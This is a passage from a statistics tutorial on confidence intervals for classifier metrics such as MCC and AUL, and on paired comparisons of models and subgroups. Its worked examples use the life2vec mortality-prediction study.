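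Collecting more positives is the better remedy. For recall, the sample size is the number of positives, and for precision it is the number of people flagged. Anglin calculates that estimating a recall of 70% to within 5 percentage points takes about 320 positives. If 1.5% of people die, that requires a test set of about 21,000 people.

### Formulas for MCC

The formulas for proportions do not apply to MCC, but the delta method gives an interval without any resampling. It calculates how steeply the score changes with each cell of the confusion table, and combines these slopes with the chance variation in the cells. Itaya, Tamura and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient*, derive the slopes for MCC. If TP, FP, FN and TN are shares of all tested people and D = √(π(1 − π)θ(1 − θ)), the slopes are:

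- for TP: TN / D − (MCC / 2) × (1/θ + 1/π)
- for FP: −FN / D − (MCC / 2) × (1/θ + 1/(1 − π))
- for FN: −FP / D − (MCC / 2) × (1/(1 − θ) + 1/π)
- for TN: TP / D − (MCC / 2) × (1/(1 − θ) + 1/(1 − π))

To get the variance of MCC, we multiply each cell's share by the square of its slope, add the four results, and divide by n. (The general formula also subtracts the square of the average slope, but for MCC that average is zero.) The table shows this calculation for the 1,000 people, where MCC is 0.3015 and D is 0.0637.

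| Cell | Share | Slope | Share × slope² |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0.024 | 8.54 | 1.752 |
| False positives | 0.096 | −1.66 | 0.266 |
| False negatives | 0.016 | −5.45 | 0.475 |
| True negatives | 0.864 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The last column adds up to 2.494, so the standard error is √(2.494 / 1,000) = 0.050, and the interval runs from 0.204 to 0.399. The 40 people who died contribute 89% of the variance, and the 864 true negatives contribute almost none.

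This simple interval is always symmetrical, although the chance variation of a high MCC is not. Itaya and colleagues therefore also apply Fisher's z transformation, which stretches the scale near −1 and 1:

1. Convert MCC to z = ½ × ln((1 + MCC) / (1 − MCC)). Here z is 0.311.
2. Divide the standard error by 1 − MCC². This gives 0.055.
3. Calculate z ± 1.96 × 0.055, which is 0.204 to 0.419.
4. Convert both limits back with (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2z) + 1). The interval runs from 0.201 to 0.396.

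For ordinary correlations, textbooks give a shortcut in which the variance of z is 1 / (n − 3). It assumes that both variables follow normal curves, and so does not work for two yes-or-no variables. Itaya and colleagues simulated a million test sets for each of many settings and compared the coverage of all three methods. These are some of the results:

| Prevalence | True MCC | People tested | Simple | Fisher's z | Shortcut |
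|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | 50 | 91.5% | 93.7% | 88.2% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 500 | 94.7% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 50 | 85.8% | 94.1% | 62.3% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 500 | 94.1% | 95.1% | 57.1% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 50 | 88.5% | 97.2% | 79.7% |

Fisher's z is better than the simple method in small samples, and by 500 people the two are nearly the same. The shortcut doesn't improve with more data. The coverage figures exclude test sets where no interval could be calculated. At a prevalence of 10% with 50 people and a true MCC of 0.8, Fisher's z failed in 11% of the sets, mostly because the model happened to make no mistakes, which made the measured MCC exactly 1. The bootstrap fails in the same situation.

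Itaya and colleagues did not simulate events rarer than 10%. A test on 500 people at a prevalence of 1% has about five positives, the same as a test on 50 people at 10%, so the rows for 50 people are probably a better guide to such a test than the rows for 500. The formulas assume that prevalence varies by chance, so they correspond to the plain bootstrap. For life2vec's rebuilt mortality table, they give the ±0.0081 shown earlier.

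Tamura, Itaya and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Inference of the Matthews Correlation Coefficient for Multiclass Classification*, extend both methods to three or more outcomes, such as death, emigration or neither. They consider three versions of MCC. The first averages the MCCs of each class against the rest. The second pools all classes and is a rescaled plain accuracy, so it loses MCC's advantage on rare outcomes. The third is Gorodkin's correlation for several classes.

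When a class was rare, coverage was lowest for the first version, the averaged MCC. In one simulation, the rarest of three classes made up 6% of cases, about three in a test set of 50. The simple interval for the averaged MCC had 83% coverage, and Fisher's z raised it only to 85%. For Gorodkin's version, coverage was 91% with the simple method and 95% with Fisher's z. With 400 cases, coverage was between 94% and 96% for all the intervals.

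### An interval for AUL

The supplement has no intervals for AUL, but we can estimate them from the formulas for AUC. If we hold the prevalence fixed, the earlier conversion from AUC to AUL also converts the limits of an interval. André and colleagues list Hanley and McNeil's 1982 formula among the standard methods for AUC. *A modified Wald interval for the area under the ROC curve* offers another, for studies in which the researchers choose the numbers of positives and negatives in advance. A stratified bootstrap also assumes that these numbers are set in advance.

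Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of ±0.005 for life2vec on mortality, based on an AUC of 0.873 and 7,600 deaths. The interval for life2vec's AUL of 0.845 would then run from about 0.840 to 0.850. The normal curves fitted to the results give a slightly narrower interval, ±0.004. With 6,000 deaths, either interval would be about an eighth wider.

A quicker method uses only the ranks. AUL is an average of one contribution from each positive, so for a rare event its standard error is close to the standard deviation of these contributions divided by the square root of the number of positives.

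Stratifying matters much less for AUL than for MCC. In samples of 100,000 people, chance variation in the number of deaths would change life2vec's AUL by about 0.0003, roughly a tenth of its standard error.

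## Comparing models and groups

When researchers test two models on the same people, the difference between the scores needs its own confidence interval. The models' separate intervals are a poor substitute because the two scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, a test set with many deaths from road accidents would probably lower both. MCC can also differ between groups, such as men and women, because death is more common in one group, even if the model has the same recall and false positive rate in both.

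### Why the same people matter

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice their covariance. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) uses this formula to justify paired tests of small improvements. If two scores each have a standard error of s and the correlation between them is ρ, the standard error of their difference is s × √(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.41s if the scores are uncorrelated, s if the correlation is 0.5, and 0.45s if it is 0.9.

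Suppose a new and an old model classify the same 500 images. Both are right on 425 and both are wrong on 30. The new model alone is right on 25, and the old model alone is right on 20, so their accuracies are 90% and 89%. The 455 images on which they agree in being right or wrong don't affect the difference. The new model leads by 5 images, with a standard error of about √45 = 6.7 images, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

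Leads of this size are common. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 347 papers from a 2023 conference. In the classification papers, the median gain in accuracy was 0.01 and the median test set had 500 images. More than 80% of all the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods, but only 13% of the classification papers tested whether the gain was significant. For 86% of the classification papers, the estimated probability that the top-ranked model was no better than the second was above 5%. The papers rarely report how often two models are right on the same images, so Christodoulou and colleagues took typical values from other data, and their conclusion also held for higher and lower values.

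### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap changes only a few steps of the procedure for a single score:

1. Draw n people from the test set with replacement.
2. Score both models on these same people.
3. Subtract one score from the other and keep the difference.
4. Repeat several thousand times, and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences.

If a draw contains more of the deaths that both models missed, both scores fall and the difference between them barely changes. Drawing different people for each model would remove this advantage. The method works for any score, including AUL and expected cost.

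*Calibrated Tree-Neural Fusion for Fine-Grained Vegetation Community Classification* (2026) uses this procedure and also calculates a p-value from the same differences. It counts the differences that are zero or below and those that are zero or above, adds one to the smaller count, divides by the number of repetitions plus one, and doubles the result. With 5,000 repetitions, the smallest possible p-value is 2 / 5,001, or 0.0004.

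### A formula for the difference in MCC

Itaya and colleagues extend their formulas for a single MCC to the difference between two. Each person falls in one cell of each model's confusion table, which gives eight possible combinations. For each combination, we subtract the second model's slope from the first's, square the result, and multiply it by the share of people with that combination. We then add up the eight products and divide by n to get the variance of the difference between the two MCCs.

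A second model that also flagged 120 of the 1,000 people from the previous section, but correctly flagged only 20 of the 40 who died, would have an MCC of 0.239, compared with 0.302 for the example model.

| People | Number | Slope, example model | Slope, rival | Difference | Share × difference² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Died, both flagged | 18 | 8.54 | 9.53 | −0.98 | 0.017 |
| Died, only example model flagged | 6 | 8.54 | −4.69 | 13.23 | 1.051 |
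| Died, only rival flagged | 2 | −5.45 | 9.53 | −14.97 | 0.448 |
| Died, neither flagged | 14 | −5.45 | −4.69 | −0.76 | 0.008 |
| Survived, both flagged | 70 | −1.66 | −1.43 | −0.23 | 0.004 |
| Survived, only example model flagged | 26 | −1.66 | 0.05 | −1.72 | 0.077 |
| Survived, only rival flagged | 30 | 0.05 | −1.43 | 1.48 | 0.066 |
| Survived, neither flagged | 834 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.000 |

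The last column adds up to 1.671, so the standard error is √(1.671 / 1,000) = 0.041. The difference of 0.063 has an interval from −0.017 to 0.143. If we wrongly treated the two scores as independent, the interval would run from −0.075 to 0.201. The eight people whose deaths only one model predicted contribute 90% of the variance.

With 3,000 people in the same proportions, the choice of method would change the conclusion, because the paired interval (0.017 to 0.109) would exclude zero and the unpaired one (−0.017 to 0.142) would include it.

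Itaya and colleagues also test two refinements for small samples. One applies Fisher's z transformation to half the difference. The other, Zou's method, combines the two models' separate intervals. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, with intervals from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the limits are:

lower = r₁ − r₂ − √((r₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − r₂)² − 2ρ(r₁ − l₁)(u₂ − r₂))

upper = r₁ − r₂ + √((u₁ − r₁)² + (r₂ − l₂)² − 2ρ(u₁ − r₁)(r₂ − l₂))

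In their simulations at a prevalence of 10%, coverage with 50 people ranged from 90% to 92% for the simple method and from 91% to 97% for Zou's. With 500 people, all three methods had coverage between 94.6% and 95.9%.

The exact calculation needs the joint counts of both models' predictions, which papers seldom report. Itaya and colleagues lacked these counts for a 2021 study that reported an MCC of 0.514 for recognising a type of DNA sequence, compared with 0.46 to 0.496 for three earlier methods. The test set had 200 positives and 200 negatives. They calculated the interval for the difference in MCC under the possible amounts of agreement between the models, and it included zero in almost every case.

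### Overlapping intervals

Overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two models are equally good, although many readers conclude that they do. Greenland and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this among common mistakes. In their example, the intervals 1.04 to 4.96 and 4.16 to 19.84 overlap, but the test for a difference gives P = 0.03. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* describes such misreadings as firmly established in those two fields.

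For two independent scores with the same standard error s, the 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92s apart, but a difference of 2.77s is already significant at the 5% level. Greenland and colleagues add that the difference is not significant if one interval contains the other score. This rule holds for independent scores but can fail for paired ones. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, a difference of s is 2.2 standard errors from zero, although each model's interval contains the other's score.

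### Life2vec against the recurrent network

The supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* doesn't give confidence intervals for the differences between models' scores, but we can estimate them with Zou's method, which also works for balanced accuracy. The correlation between the two models' scores is unknown, so the table shows the intervals for correlations of 0 and 0.5. A correlation of 0.5 is plausible, since it would mean that the two models agree on roughly 80% of the people who died.

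| Task and score | Life2vec's lead | Interval, correlation 0 | Interval, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality, C-MCC | 0.044 | 0.031 to 0.056 | 0.035 to 0.053 |
| Mortality, balanced accuracy | 0.010 | 0.002 to 0.019 | 0.004 to 0.017 |
| Emigration, C-MCC | 0.024 | 0.013 to 0.036 | 0.016 to 0.033 |
| Emigration, balanced accuracy | 0.017 | 0.000 to 0.035 | 0.005 to 0.030 |

The C-MCC intervals for mortality are far apart, and the lead is about seven standard errors even if the scores are treated as independent. For balanced accuracy, life2vec's interval of 0.782 to 0.794 overlaps slightly with the network's 0.771 to 0.783. Each score has a standard error of about 0.0031, so if the scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is about √2 × 0.0031 = 0.0043. The lead of 0.010 is therefore 2.3 standard errors, and it is larger in standard errors if the scores are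 positively correlated.

Pairing could change the conclusion only for emigration, where the lower limit for balanced accuracy is almost zero when the correlation is zero.

The first row uses 0.404 as the lower limit of the interval for life2vec's C-MCC because the supplement's figure, 0.410, appears to be a misprint. The main text of *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* gives the interval as 0.40 to 0.42, and 0.410 would have rounded to 0.41.

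Life2vec's AUL on mortality is 0.845 and the network's is 0.834. If each has the standard error of about 0.0025 estimated earlier for life2vec, the difference of 0.011 is about three times its standard error, treating the two scores as independent. Life2vec's lead on this test set is therefore unlikely to be due to chance on any of these measures, though it is small on AUL and balanced accuracy.

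If the team used the same 5,000 resampled sets for every model, they could have calculated paired intervals with little extra work by subtracting one model's score from another's on each set.

### What the 11% means

Savcisens and colleagues write that life2vec "outperforms the baselines by 11%". This is a relative difference in C-MCC, and it applies only to the strongest baseline, the recurrent network. The scores in the supplement give 12%, as calculated earlier. The 11% may come from using the rounded scores (0.41 / 0.37 = 1.108) or from dividing the difference by life2vec's score instead of the baseline's (0.044 / 0.413 = 0.107). If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the relative difference runs from about 8% to 16%.

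The figure does not mean that life2vec found 11% more deaths. In the tables rebuilt from the published scores, it found slightly fewer than the recurrent network, but with many fewer false alarms:

| Per 100,000 people | Life2vec | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths predicted, of 7,600 | 5,290 | 5,420 |
| False alarms | 11,050 | 14,500 |

A given difference between two scores also produces a larger ratio when both scores are low. On emigration, life2vec's lead in C-MCC is 17% (0.168 / 0.144 = 1.167), although the absolute lead of 0.024 is about half as large as on mortality. Researchers who report a percentage gain in MCC should therefore also give both scores and the absolute difference.

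### Beating zero and beating the life table

An MCC interval that excludes zero shows that a model does better than the majority-class baseline or a random guess. This is a weak test for predictions of death, because even life2vec's poorly performing age-and-sex baseline passes it, with a C-MCC of 0.059 and an interval from 0.051 to 0.066.

Suppose a model in a small study has an MCC of 0.20, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.28, and a life table based on age and sex has an MCC of 0.18 on the same people. The model is clearly better than chance, but the study would need an interval for the difference of 0.02 to show that the model's other data improve on age and sex alone.

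The life2vec model scores 0.354 higher than the age-and-sex baseline, with an interval of about 0.342 to 0.366 even without pairing, so chance cannot explain the gap. But the interval doesn't account for how well the baseline was fitted. A better-fitted baseline might have scored about 0.18, which would cut the lead to about 0.23.

It is also a mistake to compare two models by checking which one beats chance. On one of the personality questions, Savcisens and colleagues found that the recurrent network did significantly better than a random guess and life2vec did not, but the difference between the two models was not significant.

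### What the intervals leave out

Greenland and colleagues call confidence intervals "only a best-case measure" of uncertainty, because they are calculated as if everything else about the study were right. The intervals for life2vec don't account for several things that could change the comparison.

Retraining a neural network can change its score, which depends partly on the random starting weights and the order of the training data. The life2vec team compared three versions with different random starts, but only to check whether the versions arranged events such as diagnoses and jobs in a similar way. The team did not report how much the mortality scores varied. If each model's scores varied across retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.005, life2vec's lead in balanced accuracy would be only 1.2 standard errors, while its lead in C-MCC would still be more than 4.

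*When +1% Is Not Enough* recommends training both models from each of several random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices) and bootstrapping the differences. The test set stays fixed, so the interval covers variation from retraining but not from the choice of test people. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) resamples the test cases and averages each model's scores over its seeds. This makes the comparison depend less on one lucky training run, but the interval still treats the seeds as fixed. Resampling both seeds and people in each bootstrap repetition covers both sources of variation, although it works poorly with only two or three seeds.

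The published intervals apply to a cut-off of 0.5. If each model used its best cut-off, life2vec's lead in MCC would be about 9%, by the earlier estimate. Researchers who choose cut-offs on validation data can include the uncertainty from that choice by resampling the validation set and choosing the cut-offs again in each repetition.

**Later years and other countries.** All the resampled sets consist of Danes followed from 2016. The team had no data after 2020 to test for changes over time and urge caution about applying the results to other populations. The ranking of two models can even reverse in a new population, as happened in Brazil with the ECG and age-and-sex models that Lukyanenko and colleagues trained on Boston patients.

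**Picking the best of many models.** Christodoulou and colleagues warn against trying many models on one test set and reporting the best. If 24 equally good models have scores with a standard error of 0.0031 and a correlation of 0.5, the best score will be about 0.004 too high on average. That is almost half of life2vec's lead in balanced accuracy. On a test set with a hundredth as many people, the excess would be about 0.04. An ordinary interval for the best model's score doesn't account for this bias, because it is calculated as if the researchers had chosen that model in advance.

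The life2vec team avoided this problem by choosing settings on validation data. They tried 56 configurations of life2vec and 24 of the recurrent network, and used the test set only for the final scores.

### Comparing groups

The main text of *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* reports that life2vec performs better for younger people and for women. The supplement also reports better performance for younger people, but describes performance as similar for the two sexes. The preprint contains the same two statements about sex. Both statements may be true, because the main text refers to a chart that splits men and women by age, while the supplement compares all men with all women. Neither version gives an interval for the difference.

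These comparisons use C-MCC, which depends on how common death is in each group. The next table shows two invented groups in which a model has the same recall and the same false positive rate.

| | Higher-risk group | Lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| People | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deaths | 800 | 200 |
| Deaths predicted | 560 | 140 |
| False alarms | 1,104 | 1,176 |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 12% |
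| Precision | 34% | 11% |
| MCC | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| MCC recalculated for a prevalence of 5% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

From the MCCs alone, a reader would think the model was much worse at separating deaths from survivals in the lower-risk group. Equal MCCs can also be misleading, because to reach an MCC of 0.42 in the lower-risk group with the same recall, the model would need a false positive rate of 3.7%, less than a third of its rate in the other group.

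For life2vec, the difference in death rates should raise the scores for older people and men, who die more often. Savcisens and colleagues report the opposite, so recall or the false positive rate probably differs between the groups. The "semi-random" subsample might also have changed how common death was in each group.

Recall and the false positive rate also need careful interpretation, because they depend on where a shared cut-off falls in each group. Suppose a model ranks people equally well in both invented groups (AUC 0.87) and flags everyone whose real risk is above 5%. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, recall is 87% in the higher-risk group and 58% in the lower-risk one, and the false positive rates are 31% and 8%. Both rates are higher in the higher-risk group because more of its members are above the cut-off.

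Researchers comparing groups should therefore report, for each group:

- the number of people and the number of deaths;
- recall, the false positive rate and precision at the cut-off in use;
- AUC among the people in that group, because AUC for the whole population also rewards the model for ranking older people above younger ones;
- the same scores for a life-table baseline.

They can add MCC if they recalculate it at a common prevalence.

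The groups contain different people, so their scores cannot be paired. The bootstrap should resample each group separately and record the difference between their scores. This difference is uncertain when the groups are small. With a recall of 70%, the interval is about ±3 percentage points for a group with 1,000 deaths and ±6 for one with 200. The recall of these two groups would have to differ by about 7 points for the interval around the difference to exclude zero.

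In the life2vec supplement, the scale on the chart of deaths by age and sex runs to about 1,000 per group, and the youngest groups probably had far fewer. The preprint based its group scores on 20,000 people and the published version used 100,000, which would make the preprint's intervals more than twice as wide. With 12 groups there are 66 pairs to compare, so about three pairs would appear to differ at the 5% level even if the model worked equally well in every group.
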